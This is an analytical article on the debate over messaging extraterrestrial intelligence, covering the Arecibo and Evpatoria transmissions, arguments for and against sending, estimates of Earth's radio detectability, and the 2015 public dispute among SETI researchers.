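# Messaging Extraterrestrial Intelligence: The Debate over Whether to Transmit

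## The first messages and the case for sending them, 1974 to 2006

Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means deliberately sending signals, usually by radio, towards stars where another civilization might receive them. It grew out of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers look for signs of technology elsewhere without transmitting. Since 1974 scientists, artists and companies have sent more than two dozen messages, and nobody has answered. Opponents fear that a hostile civilization could receive one, and they object that a few people are taking that risk on behalf of everyone. Advocates think the danger is far-fetched and believe that staying silent also has drawbacks.

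Astronomers once treated listening and sending as parts of one project, as Williams (2026) recounts in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part I*. Frank Drake, the American radio astronomer who ran the first SETI search in 1960, was also the main designer of the first radio message to the stars. Both activities go back to a calculation published in 1959 by the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) explains that their calculation showed human transmitters were becoming just powerful enough for human receivers to detect across interstellar distances. A civilization with similar equipment could therefore both send and receive interstellar signals.

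### How a telescope becomes a transmitter

The dish of a radio telescope is a curved mirror that reflects waves from a distant source to one point, the focus, where the receiver sits. The dish can also transmit. A transmitter at the focus sends waves onto the dish, which reflects them outward in a narrow, nearly parallel beam. Astronomers bounce such beams off asteroids and planets to study them, a technique called planetary radar. To send an interstellar message, they point the same equipment at a star.

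The beam still spreads a little. Its width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the diameter of the dish. The Arecibo dish in Puerto Rico was 300 metres across and transmitted at 12.5 centimetres, so its beam was about 1/2,400 of a radian wide, or a twentieth of the apparent width of the full Moon. Concentrating the power in such a narrow beam makes the signal there much stronger than if the transmitter radiated equally in every direction. For a perfect dish of diameter D transmitting at wavelength λ, this increase, called the gain, is a factor of (πD/λ)², or about 57 million with Arecibo's figures.

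The beam weakens with distance, however. It grows in both width and height as it travels, so its power spreads over an area that increases with the square of the distance. A star 25,000 light years away is 1,000 times farther than one 25 light years away (a light year is the distance light travels in a year), so the same beam arrives there 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, times weaker. A listener at the farther star would need a dish 1,000 times wider than one at the nearer star to collect the same signal.

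### The Arecibo message and Ryle's protest

On 16 November 1974 more than 200 guests came to Arecibo to celebrate the telescope's new radar transmitter and resurfaced dish. Drake, whose organisation ran the observatory, ended the ceremony by transmitting 1,679 binary digits over just under three minutes. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, a recipient can arrange the digits in a rectangle only with those side lengths. The right arrangement shows a crude picture of the numbers one to ten, the chemical elements of life, the double helix of DNA, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope.

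Drake aimed at M13, a globular cluster of several hundred thousand stars about 25,000 light years away. His daughter Nadia Drake writes in Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth’s First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50* that he chose it because it would be overhead during the ceremony and the dish could not steer far. She adds that most of the cluster's stars will have moved out of the beam by the time it arrives. The beam is 1/2,400 of a radian wide, so it will be only about ten light years across at that distance, while M13 is more than a hundred light years across. An early account in Cosmic Search's *Issue 7* (1980) was therefore wrong to say that the beam would widen to take in every star in the cluster.

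The message is therefore better judged as a demonstration than as a serious attempt at contact. The observatory's staff said in 1975 that it demonstrated that radio astronomy had become good enough for interstellar communication. In SpaceDaily's *SETI Call To ET Celebrates 25th Anniversary*, Donald Campbell, a research associate at Arecibo at the time of the transmission, called it "strictly a symbolic event, to show that we could do it." It is also doubtful that any recipient could read the picture. Drake had earlier mailed a similar puzzle of 551 digits to the few people who had attended a 1961 meeting on SETI, and only one of them solved it.

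Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a Nobel laureate, still objected. He wrote to Drake that it was "very hazardous to reveal our existence and location to the Galaxy", since any creatures there might be malevolent or hungry. Popular histories, including daviddarling.info's *opposition to CETI*, add that Ryle asked the International Astronomical Union to condemn such transmissions. Penny (2013), in *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, searched Ryle's and the Union's archives and found no such letter. He did find a private letter from 1976 in which Bernard Lovell of the Jodrell Bank observatory asked the Union to consider whether astronomers should alert governments and start a wider international discussion. Lovell apparently wrote it after Ryle and others had approached him. The Union consulted Drake and decided to do nothing.

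In 1977 Ryle explained to a member of the public that he thought it wrong for one group of scientists in one country to plan powerful transmissions without a proper international discussion first. That objection would hold even if he were wrong about the danger from hungry aliens. Drake's reply to Ryle addressed only the danger. "It's too late to worry about giving ourselves away," he said, because television and military radar had already done so. This claim about leakage, the radio energy that escapes Earth as a by-product, later became a dispute of its own.

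Accounts of Drake's later feelings about the message differ. He told his daughter on the 40th anniversary that the event had "the aura of human beings doing something marvelous". John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board and a determined opponent of METI, reports in *Reviewing METI* (2016) that Drake told him he regretted it. Gertz also denies that the message set a precedent for signalling to nearby stars. He points out that the same transmission would be a million times stronger at 29 light years than at M13, which he places 29,000 light years away, because signal strength falls with the square of distance.

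### The transmissions from Evpatoria

Alexander Zaitsev, a radio engineer at the Institute of Radio Engineering and Electronics near Moscow, worked with various partners to send three messages to nearby stars between 1999 and 2003. They used the planetary radar at Evpatoria in Crimea, a 70-metre dish with a 150-kilowatt transmitter. His *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (2006) describes the messages and his rules for choosing targets. The targets should be stable, preferably single stars much like the Sun, and between four and seven billion years old, so that life would have had time to develop.

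Cosmic Call 1 was a small encyclopedia of 370,967 bits in an invented symbolic language. The Teen Age Message of 2001 began with a plain tone, from which recipients could learn something about the space the signal had crossed. It continued with music played on a theremin, an electronic instrument whose pure notes degrade little in transit, and ended with 28 binary pictures. Cosmic Call 2, in 2003, combined fragments of all the earlier messages.

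| Message | Target star | Distance (light years) | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic Call 1 (1999) | Gliese 777 | 51.8 | April 2051 |
| Cosmic Call 1 | 15 Sagittae | 57.6 | February 2057 |
| Cosmic Call 1 | HD 178428 | 68.3 | October 2067 |
| Cosmic Call 1 | 16 Cygni A | 70.5 | November 2069 |
| Teen Age Message (2001) | 47 Ursae Majoris | 45.9 | July 2047 |
| Teen Age Message | HD 76151 | 55.7 | May 2057 |
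| Teen Age Message | 37 Geminorum | 56.3 | December 2057 |
| Teen Age Message | HD 126053 | 57.4 | January 2059 |
| Teen Age Message | HD 193664 | 57.4 | January 2059 |
| Teen Age Message | HD 197076 | 68.5 | February 2070 |
| Cosmic Call 2 (2003) | Gliese 49 | 32.8 | April 2036 |
| Cosmic Call 2 | Gliese 208 | 37.1 | August 2040 |
| Cosmic Call 2 | 55 Cancri | 40.9 | May 2044 |
| Cosmic Call 2 | HD 10307 | 41.2 | September 2044 |
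| Cosmic Call 2 | 47 Ursae Majoris | 45.9 | May 2049 |

Gliese 49 is the closest of these stars. The signal sent to it on 6 July 2003 will take 32.8 years to get there, arriving in April 2036. An immediate reply would take just as long to return, so it could not reach Earth before early 2069. No reply to any other transmission in the table could arrive sooner. A reply from 16 Cygni A could not arrive before 2140.

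Evpatoria's beam had only about a tenth of Arecibo's effective power, by the figures in Centauri Dreams' *Whispering At The Stars* (2017). But its targets are hundreds of times closer than M13, so even at 16 Cygni A, the farthest of them, the signal should arrive roughly ten thousand times stronger than the Arecibo message will at M13. The transmissions also lasted longer, with each Cosmic Call running for about 15 hours in all. Recipients might still be unable to read them. Zaitsev's estimate of 60 bits per second over 70 light years is for a receiving antenna of a million square metres, far larger than any on Earth when he wrote.

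### Zaitsev's case for transmitting

Zaitsev's best-known argument starts from the fact that humans listen for messages far more than they send them. In *The SETI Paradox* (2006), he counted about a hundred search programmes with several years of listening between them, against 37 hours of transmission in all of history. If other civilizations behave the same way, everybody is listening, nobody is sending, and nobody will ever hear anything. "Searching is meaningless if no one feels the need to transmit," he wrote. This would also explain the Great Silence, the absence so far of any confirmed sign of other civilizations.

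He put the point into the Drake equation, a chain of factors that Drake devised for estimating N, the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × f_m × L

R\* is the rate at which stars form, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of planets per system suited to life. The next three factors are the fractions of those planets on which life appears, intelligence develops and communications technology follows. L is how long a civilization gives off detectable signals. Zaitsev added f_m, the fraction of communicating civilizations that deliberately send messages. Judging by humanity, the one known case, he thought f_m was close to zero, which would greatly reduce the product.

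Zaitsev considered it a duty to break the silence, and he thought a civilization that does so earns the right to hear from others. He therefore coined the term METI and distinguished it from "active SETI", which he defined as transmitting in order to attract a reply. METI has the larger aim of letting others know that they are not alone, and it succeeds when they learn this, whether or not they reply. The distinction let him avoid an objection from the Soviet astrophysicist Viktorii Shvartsman, that senders learn nothing because a reply may take thousands of years. But if the benefit goes to the recipients, the people who bear the risk need some other reason to accept it. Zaitsev conceded that the altruistic motive convinces only a few and that no strict proof of the need for METI is possible.

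He tried to supply one in *Rationale for METI* (2011), arguing that civilizations that hide out of fear will lose interest in the world and die of apathy. His only support was earlier speculation by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, and human societies have survived for nearly all of their history without sending messages to extraterrestrials.

Zaitsev called the fear of transmitting "METI-phobia" and traced it to Ryle, who he said had demanded an international ban. Ryle's 1977 letter asks for something milder. Zaitsev saw a double standard in the fear, arguing that people who dread an all-powerful, aggressive civilization should believe that it has already found Earth, or soon will, through the military radars that have run day and night for decades, so a few messages can hardly matter. This is a fair point about danger if the radars are as visible as he assumed, but it does not address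 Ryle's other complaint, about who decides. Zaitsev agreed that the question of transmitting was too big for the small group of SETI specialists who then advised on it. He wanted a METI Institute and a METI study group alongside them, which would have handed much of the advising to people already committed to sending.

### Does the paradox oblige us?

The paradox is valid in that every search fails if no civilization ever gives off a detectable signal, but that signal need not be a message. SETI also looks for waste heat, pollution in a planet's atmosphere and stray radio emissions, and f_m does not belong in an estimate of how many civilizations could be found in those ways. Cortellesi (2020), who defends METI, revises the argument for this reason in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, holding that at least one civilization must choose not to suppress the whole range of signs it gives off, of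 which messages are only the most effective. This version is easier to accept and requires much less of us than Zaitsev's.

If deliberate messages are the only hope of contact, some civilization must send them, but it need not be ours. Zaitsev could answer that if every civilization reasoned this way, none would transmit. That answer works only if civilizations are in much the same position, and they almost certainly aren't. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (Billingham and Benford, 2011) calls humans "essentially the youngest communicating civilization in the Galaxy". *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (Gertz, 2016) argues that we are in our first century of being able to send and receive interstellar signals, and that the chance that any civilization we detect is also in its first century is vanishingly small.

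The odds depend on how long civilizations last. If they can typically communicate for a million years, the chance of meeting one in its first hundred years is 1 in 10,000. If they last three hundred years, the chance is 1 in 3, and Gertz's claim fails. But in that case few would exist at any one time, and many would be gone before an answer could reach them, so neither searching nor sending would be likely to succeed. If contact is a realistic hope, the other civilization is probably much older than ours and has had more time to build transmitters and study its surroundings, so a rule that newcomers listen first would still leave plenty of potential senders.

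Advocates reply that the older civilizations may be watching us and may prefer not to transmit until we make an explicit first move. Douglas Vakoch argued this in 2011, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026). It is possible, but it is a further guess about how aliens behave, and the paradox does not support it.

Age isn't the only way to break the tie. Kerins (2020), in *Mutual detectability*, proposes that the duty to transmit should fall on whichever side has the better evidence that the other exists, provided both can work out which side that is. His example is planets that pass in front of their stars as seen from Earth, and from which Earth can be seen passing in front of the Sun. Each side can measure how much starlight the other's planet blocks. A planet crossing a dim star blocks less light in total, so inhabitants of such a planet get a clearer signal of Earth than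 we get of them. For planets at a temperature suited to life, Kerins finds that they have the better evidence when

R_p / R_Earth ≲ (L\* / L_Sun)^(−1/7)

where R_p is the planet's radius and L\* the star's luminosity. Around a star with 8% of the Sun's light, that covers planets up to about 1.4 times the radius of Earth. We could aim our searches at such systems and stay silent without running into the paradox, although Kerins admits that their inhabitants might keep quiet out of fear as well. For an Earth-sized planet around a star brighter than the Sun the rule gives the opposite answer, and the duty to transmit is ours. Kerins expects these cases to be a small minority, because bright stars are rarer and burn out sooner.

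## Is Earth already visible, and would contact do harm? 2006 to 2014

Drake had told Ryle that it was too late to worry about giving ourselves away. After 2006, advocates of transmitting made this their main answer to warnings about hostile aliens.

Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, argued in *Are transmissions to space dangerous?* (2012) that any society able to threaten us could also pick up the television and radar signals we leak, so a ban on messages "would fail to keep our existence secret". His popular article *It's too late to worry that the aliens will find us* explains that only a society near our own level could receive a deliberate message yet miss those signals, and that such a society is no threat. A society that could threaten us would not need the message, because it could use its own star as a gravitational lens, with the star's gravity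 bending passing light towards a focus, and see even the glow of our street lamps.

Shostak also argues in *Sending Signals Into Space* (2014) that restricting strong signals would put an "unending" brake on technology. Two of his opponents, John Billingham and James Benford, give this some support. In *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'*, they expect that people will one day drive spacecraft with microwave beams about 5,000 times stronger than Arecibo's. A permanent ban on strong signals would rule that out, though the pause on messages that they want would not.

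Zaitsev (2008), in *Detection Probability of Terrestrial Radio Signals by a Hostile Super-civilization*, estimated that radar astronomers had made about 1,400 sets of transmissions, compared with 16 for METI. The radar beams had covered 2,000 times as much sky and run for 500 times as long. He multiplied these two ratios and concluded that aliens were a million times more likely to detect the radar transmissions than the METI ones. He argued that anyone afraid of METI should therefore ban radar astronomy first, which would be foolish because we need it to track dangerous asteroids.

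The multiplication counts the same hours twice, because if 500 times the hours cover 2,000 times the sky, each patch of sky gets only a quarter as long. The right factor is about 2,000 for a civilization that watches Earth continuously and about 500 for one that looks at a random moment. Even these figures assume that listeners lie in random directions, whereas Zaitsev aimed at stars because listeners might be there. Billingham and Benford count about 2,000 roughly Sun-like stars within 100 light years. The radars had swept about 0.2% of the sky by Zaitsev's figures, so they would have passed over three or four of those stars by chance. His own messages went to 14 nearby stars, for up to four hours each.

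### How far the signals carry

Range depends on more than power. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, give the greatest distance at which a given antenna can detect a signal as

r ∝ √(PG / Bν)

where P is the transmitter's power, G its gain, ν its frequency and B its bandwidth, the spread of frequencies that the signal occupies. Bandwidth matters because a receiver collects noise from every frequency it listens to. A pure tone stands out much farther away than the same power spread over a wide band.

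Broadcast leakage goes out in most directions all the time, but it is weak. Billingham and Benford calculate that Parkes, a large Australian radio telescope, could not detect Earth's television even from Alpha Centauri, 4.25 light years away. Detecting it from 50 light years would take an antenna of about one square kilometre. Haqq-Misra and colleagues get the same result for a television station's carrier wave, the steady tone that carries the programme. The agreement makes the result more credible, because Billingham and Benford oppose METI, while Lone Signal, a company that sent messages from the public into space, funded the other study.

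Shostak had claimed in 2010 that an antenna the size of Chicago could detect us from a few hundred light years away. Billingham and Benford replied that it would cost 60 trillion dollars, nearly the world's annual output. But they gave Chicago an area of 24,800 square kilometres, about 40 times that of the city itself and far more than an observer at that distance would need. The area required grows with the square of the distance, and an observer 300 light years away needs 36 square kilometres. At their price per square metre, that would cost about 86 billion dollars, which a civilization able to wage interstellar war could surely afford.

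Shostak is probably right that such a civilization could detect our broadcasts, but it may not have done so. It would have to build the antenna and point it at the Sun after our broadcasts had arrived, and the Sun is one of some 50,000 roughly Sun-like stars within 300 light years. A message aimed at the civilization would be easier to detect. Gertz makes a similar objection to the gravitational lens. A telescope using a Sun-like star as a lens would have to sit directly opposite its target, 550 times as far from the star as Earth is from the Sun. In an ordinary orbit it could see Earth at most once in 13,000 years, so he thinks aliens would need many millions of these telescopes to be sure of catching our leakage. His objection applies to a civilization that searches at random, but one that had noticed the oxygen in our atmosphere, which began to rise about 2.4 billion years ago, could deliberately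 place a single telescope to observe Earth.

Planetary radar is millions of times stronger than television in the direction of its beam, but the beam is narrow and rarely on. In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026), a radar astronomer reports more than 85 hours of 450-kilowatt transmissions over about 20 years. That is over twice the total Zaitsev gives for all METI up to 2006, but only 0.05% of that 20-year period. Gertz suggests that operators could mute the radar whenever an asteroid passes in front of a nearby star.

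Zaitsev also relied on military radars, whose detectability is harder to assess. Haqq-Misra and colleagues list an American early-warning radar as detectable at 60,000 light years, but their formula gives about 3,000, and only if all the radar's power falls within a tenth of a hertz. If the power were spread over a kilohertz, the range would be about 30 light years. Billingham and Benford think modern military radars, which hop between frequencies, are undetectable.

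### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has strengthened the case that Earth is visible, at least at short range. NASA's Deep Space Network is a set of large dishes in California, Spain and Australia that sends commands to distant spacecraft. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, examined 20 years of its schedules. A typical transmission uses 20 kilowatts and a 70-metre dish, which gives it nearly half the effective power (transmitter power times gain) of Cosmic Call 1. A telescope like the 100-metre one at Green Bank in West Virginia could detect it in half an hour from about 7 parsecs, or 23 light years. There are 128 known systems of stars and brown dwarfs (dim objects between planets and stars in mass) within that distance.

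The network's dishes were in use for 92.5 antenna-years over those two decades, so on average four or five were working at any moment. Their beams covered about 15% of the sky, mostly near the plane in which the planets orbit. If nearby systems are evenly spread, about 19 of the 128 have been in a beam. Few were in one for long, and even in the strip of sky from which observers could see Earth cross the Sun, the average was 13 minutes a year. But the network was transmitting toward the point directly behind Mars 77% of the time. An observer who knew the planets' orbits and watched when Earth and Mars lined up would have an excellent chance of detecting a transmission.

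Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, asked from how far away today's best instruments could detect present-day Earth. For radio, they assumed an hour's observation with the Square Kilometre Array, a telescope under construction in South Africa and Australia. Planetary radar was detectable from by far the greatest distance, 12,000 light years, though no radar signal has yet travelled more than a small fraction of that. City lights were detectable from only 0.036 light years, so seeing Shostak's street lamps would require something like a gravitational lens.

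Their figure of 65 light years for the Deep Space Network looks too low. It assumes a 70-metre dish with a 400-kilowatt transmitter, whose effective power they put at 965 million watts. The usual formula for gain gives about 960 billion watts, which suggests an error in units. Scaling down from their radar result would give about 2,600 light years for a pure tone sent at 20 times the network's usual power.

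| Signal | Assumed receiver | Range in light years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone networks | Square Kilometre Array, one hour | 4 | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Television carrier wave | One square kilometre | 50 | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |
| Typical Deep Space Network beam | Green Bank, half an hour | 23 | Fan and colleagues |
| Cosmic Call 1, readable | Square Kilometre Array scale | 19 | Billingham and Benford |
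| Cosmic Call 1, detectable but unreadable | Same, four hours | 648 | Billingham and Benford |
| Arecibo radar, pure tone | Square Kilometre Array, one hour | 12,000 | Sheikh and colleagues |

Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur, in *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023), identify mobile phone masts as an important new source of Earth's radio leakage. *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026) describes a shift over 50 years from a few powerful narrowband transmitters to a mixture of millions of weaker sources, which a conventional search could easily mistake for noise. Gertz's claim that Earth grows quieter every year is too simple, because we emit plenty of radio energy in forms that are harder to detect.

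Zaitsev's messages would still stand out from Earth's radio leakage at the stars he chose. A civilization there with a receiver on the scale of the Square Kilometre Array could detect Cosmic Call 1, though not read it. Without the message, it would need a bigger instrument or more luck to notice us, so the transmission does make those civilizations more likely to detect Earth.

### Hawking's warning

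The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known warning about contact in a Discovery Channel documentary in April 2010, which Billingham and Benford summarised soon afterwards. Hawking thought it might be unwise to transmit, because a civilization much older than ours might have almost unlimited power and could, for example, harness the whole output of its star. He pointed to what happened to the indigenous peoples of the Caribbean in the centuries after Columbus landed. He did not object to listening.

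The comparison with Columbus shows how little control the weaker side may have after contact, but it is poor evidence of how likely harm is. Columbus came in person, wanted land and gold, and brought diseases that could infect the people he met. Aliens who can only exchange messages could not seize land or gold or spread disease, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues think such aliens would gain little by harming a civilization they could not otherwise reach.

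Aliens who can travel are more worrying, but plunder is an unlikely motive. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, points out that anyone who can survive a long interstellar voyage must know how to recycle nearly everything, and that asteroids are easier to mine than an inhabited planet. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, criticize many writers for assuming one particular scenario based on their own hopes and fears. That criticism could apply to both Hawking's analogy and the belief that old civilizations must have outgrown violence.

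### If nobody has come, can anybody attack?

In *What the Fermi Paradox tells us about the dangers of active SETI*, Paolo Musso (2006) of the University of Insubria in Italy proposed that METI adds no significant risk whichever explanation of the Great Silence is true, though he said he had still to check this hypothesis. Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite his 2012 overview, *The problem of active SETI*, among other works, for the view that METI poses little risk because Earth's reflected light already reveals life here. Gertz, an opponent of Musso's position, reports that Musso also held that interstellar flight is probably impossible for ships, probes and warheads alike, since otherwise "there should be some evidence for their presence".

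We have hardly looked for such evidence. Sheikh and colleagues calculated that Arecibo's radar could have detected a reflective balloon 41 metres across only within about 15% of the distance from Earth to the Sun. A silent probe farther out could easily escape notice. Slow interstellar flight is possible, since the Voyager spacecraft are already on their way out of the solar system. David Brin, a novelist and physicist who opposes METI, writes of the "disruptive plausibility" of interstellar travel in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, on his website.

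An attacker need not have been here before, either. If civilizations attack only neighbours they have noticed, an unnoticed planet will have been left in peace, but its peaceful past does not show what would happen after it sends a message. A weapon also would not have to carry a crew or slow down on arrival. Korhonen calculates that one tonne moving at a tenth of the speed of light would strike with the energy of 107 million tonnes of TNT, about twice that of the largest nuclear explosion. At half the speed of light, the figure is 3.3 billion tonnes, or half the world's nuclear arsenal.

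The silence is evidence against some kinds of hostile civilization. One that spread from star to star and stripped each system of its resources would probably have left signs we could see. Korhonen adds that an ancient hostile civilization would have had time to plant automatic sentinels around most stars, and no reason to wait until its victims had developed technology before attacking.

Korhonen disagrees with Musso about what would motivate an attack. Musso thought that only a "very evil species" with an "almost satanic will" would destroy another civilization. Korhonen answers that fear would be enough, particularly for a species confined to one planetary system that learns of neighbours able to build fast spacecraft. Yet he also rates METI as fairly low-risk, because an attacker could not be sure of killing everybody and would have to consider that we might retaliate or that the message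 might be bait. Humans cannot retaliate against another star today, so the threat of retaliation protects us only if the attacker worries about what we might be able to do by the time its weapons arrive.

### A formula with an unknown sign

Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of METI as

U = p_d⟨M⟩ − C

Here p_d is the probability that extraterrestrials detect the transmission, C is the transmission's cost, and ⟨M⟩ is the expected value to humanity of their response. The 2013 paper breaks ⟨M⟩ down as p_B M_B + p_H M_H, which is the probability of a beneficial response times its value, plus the probability of a harmful response times its (negative) value.

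For a decision about METI, p_d should be the increase in the probability of detection that the message causes, beyond what leakage and radar have already produced. If Shostak is right that this increase is zero for every civilization able to hurt us, the message adds no expected harm. It also adds no expected benefit from those civilizations, unless they are waiting for an explicit greeting. Haqq-Misra and colleagues apply similar reasoning to weak messages, which they think should continue because they add no risk and may interest the public in science. They don't reach a conclusion about powerful messages.

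The invented numbers below show why. Suppose a transmission costs 1 unit and raises the chance of detection by one in a million. Suppose also that two people disagree only about the chance of a harmful response.

| Invented example | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: chance × value | 50% × 10 million = +5 million | 50% × 10 million = +5 million |
| Harm: chance × value | 0.1% × −1 billion = −1 million | 1% × −1 billion = −10 million |
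| ⟨M⟩ | +4 million | −5 million |
| p_d⟨M⟩ | +4 | −5 |
| U, after the cost of 1 | +3 | −6 |

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 0.1% chance of harm from a 1% chance, and the decision depends on the difference. If the transmission added only one in a billion to the chance of detection, both people would get about −1, and the only loss in dispute would be wasted money. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* (2012) uses game theory to work out how often to transmit when a listener may be friendly or belligerent. The best frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the risk, so calculating it still requires knowing the risk.

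### Is the sign undecidable?

Haqq-Misra goes further and claims to prove that the sign of ⟨M⟩ is undecidable until we detect extraterrestrials. In computer science, a problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every possible input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, is undecidable. Haqq-Misra imagines a program that examines all our evidence and answers "benefit" or "harm", or else gives no answer. He then adds a second program that stops only if the first one answers. Whether we can settle the METI question then depends on whether the second program halts, and he concludes that it is undecidable too.

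The proof runs in the wrong direction. To show that a problem is as hard as the halting problem, he would have to show that solving it would also solve the halting problem. He shows only the reverse, which is also true of easy problems. For example, it is easy to decide whether 7 is prime, but one can also write a program that stops if 7 is prime and otherwise runs forever, so solving the halting problem would answer that question too. Undecidability also concerns infinite families of questions, and "Would contact help or harm us?" is a single question. If it has an answer, some program prints that answer, even though we don't know which program it is.

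The remaining argument is an informal claim, which Haqq-Misra credits to Penny, that only a detection could settle the matter. This is plausible, but a decision seldom needs certainty. Evidence about whether fast interstellar flight is feasible, or the discovery of a dead civilization's remains, could shift the odds enough to matter, as the shift from 1% to 0.1% did in the example. So Haqq-Misra is wrong to conclude that wanting to learn more first cannot justify a moratorium. In 2013, he and his colleagues had suggested that searches and studies of distant planets might improve our understanding before anyone began powerful METI. Even a detection might not settle the matter, since a signal need not reveal its senders' intentions.

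His three policy options do not depend on the proof. The first, "precautionary malevolence", assumes ⟨M⟩ is negative and rules out METI at least until SETI succeeds. The name is unfair to cautious people, who need not think aliens are malevolent, since the pessimist in the example puts the chance of harm at 1%. "Assumed benevolence" assumes ⟨M⟩ is positive and favours METI where the expected benefit justifies the cost.

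Haqq-Misra proposes "preliminary neutrality", which sets ⟨M⟩ at zero, so that U = −C. Governments then have no strong reason to pay for METI, and nobody has a reason to forbid it. Searching and sending both continue until one of them succeeds, and then all METI stops for a global discussion. But not knowing whether ⟨M⟩ is positive or negative does not make it zero. Haqq-Misra also defends the policy by arguing that contact is unlikely, but that concerns p_d rather than ⟨M⟩, and he calls success a "transformational jackpot", which implies that its value is not zero. His policy would let anyone willing to pay C transmit, while the rest of humanity would share the consequences.

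## The public split of 2015 and what followed

By the time Haqq-Misra proposed that searching and sending should continue together, the people doing them had fallen out in a dispute that began inside the SETI Institute. Shostak and Douglas Vakoch, a clinical psychologist who ran the Institute's work on composing interstellar messages, wanted to start transmitting from Arecibo to the nearest stars. Gertz, then a board member, reports that they took the plan to the acting chief executive, Edna DeVore, who alerted the executive board, and that the full board then "roundly rejected it". He gives no date, but DeVore was standing in for Tom Pierson, who died in February 2014, so the vote probably came some months before the dispute became public.

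The split became public in San Jose, where the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a 90-minute session on METI on 13 February 2015. The SETI Institute's *Should We Broadcast?* lists Vakoch and Shostak as speaking for transmitting, Brin against, and David Tatel, a federal appeals judge, on whether any existing law could guide the decision. At a press conference the day before, Brin said there were roughly 100 explanations for the silence and that about a dozen were unpleasant. Vakoch called him inconsistent because Brin had helped with a message for New Horizons, a spacecraft leaving the solar system. According to HeraldNet's *Should Earth try dialing out for E.T?*, Brin answered, "No one is going to get it!" Drake, then 84, listened from the back. He told reporters that METI was "a waste of time at the present" and compared it to emailing somebody whose name and address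 you don't know.

Just before the session, opponents released a statement drafted by members of the SETI group at the University of California, Berkeley. Its 28 signatories included Elon Musk, the planet hunter Geoff Marcy, the physicist Paul Davies, Dan Werthimer of Berkeley, Brin and Benford. Stephen Hawking did not sign, as The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* noted, though he had warned about contact five years earlier. The signatories wrote that nobody could predict whether extraterrestrials would be benign or hostile, and they demanded "a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" before anyone sent a message. One of them explained in HuffPost that they had acted because the SETI Institute seemed to want to start transmitting, which suggests that few people knew of the board's refusal.

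On 14 February the two sides met again for a workshop at the Institute, which ended without anyone being given permission to transmit. Shostak then put his case in a *New York Times* essay, *Should We Keep a Low Profile in Space?* Gertz quotes him as attributing the statement to "a small consortium of academics" and calling the fear behind it "paranoia based on nothing more than conjecture". Gertz replied, fairly, that Shostak's confidence also rested on conjecture. He also argued that the opponents were more eminent, which matters less, and one of the signatories he names, Davies, also advises METI International, which Vakoch founded in San Francisco in July 2015 to design and send messages. The organisation also searches for laser signals.

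### Gertz against Vakoch

In a 2016 paper in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, Gertz calls METI "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical". Later that year *Nature Physics* published Vakoch's letter *In defence of METI*, as Inside Outer Space reported. The letter was part of an exchange with a different critic, Mark Buchanan, but in it and in later interviews Vakoch discussed most of the issues Gertz raised.

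They disagree less than one might expect about whether listening has had a fair trial. Gertz says the SETI Institute had examined fewer than one star in 50 million, for ten minutes each and only at certain frequencies. He notes that the investor Yuri Milner had just pledged $100 million for a far more powerful search and that Shostak himself was predicting a detection within two decades, and he asks why transmission should not wait at least that long.

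Vakoch also thinks the search has barely begun. In *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he said that astronomers had listened to a few tens of thousands of stars and would reach a million within a decade. That would still be only one in 100,000 of the Galaxy's stars. He argues for sending because our present equipment can only find civilizations that beam strong signals at us, however many stars we check. This is a good answer to Gertz, but Vakoch also expects that in about two centuries we will be able to pick up leakage like our own from 500 light years away. We could then find many civilizations that send no messages, without first transmitting to them. METI would still be needed for those that have stopped leaking, a possibility Vakoch raised in 2011, according to Haqq-Misra.

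Gertz's complaint about method is harder to answer. Anyone who sends a message to a star 29 light years away should be listening 58 years later, and for years after that, because the recipients may need time to decode the message and argue about it. Advocates had made no such plans. Gertz predicted that Arecibo would be gone long before a reply could arrive, and it collapsed in 2020. A single telescope also cannot observe the star after it sets. For the project to count as science, he proposes that four dedicated telescopes around the globe listen to each star for ten years. Such a programme could send about 80 messages a century and receive at most about 40 replies.

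In Science Focus' *Should we be signalling our existence to alien life?*, Vakoch says he will be listening in 2042, when the first answer to his own organisation's message could arrive, though he doesn't expect one. He thinks the odds become realistic if people repeat the experiment "a hundred times or a thousand times or a million times". At the pace of Gertz's programme, a thousand messages would take 1,250 years and a million 1.25 million years. A cheaper scheme might go faster by sharing telescopes, but it would still need an institution that lasts for centuries. We would also learn very little from each failure, since silence from a star could mean nobody lives there, nobody was listening or nobody cared to reply.

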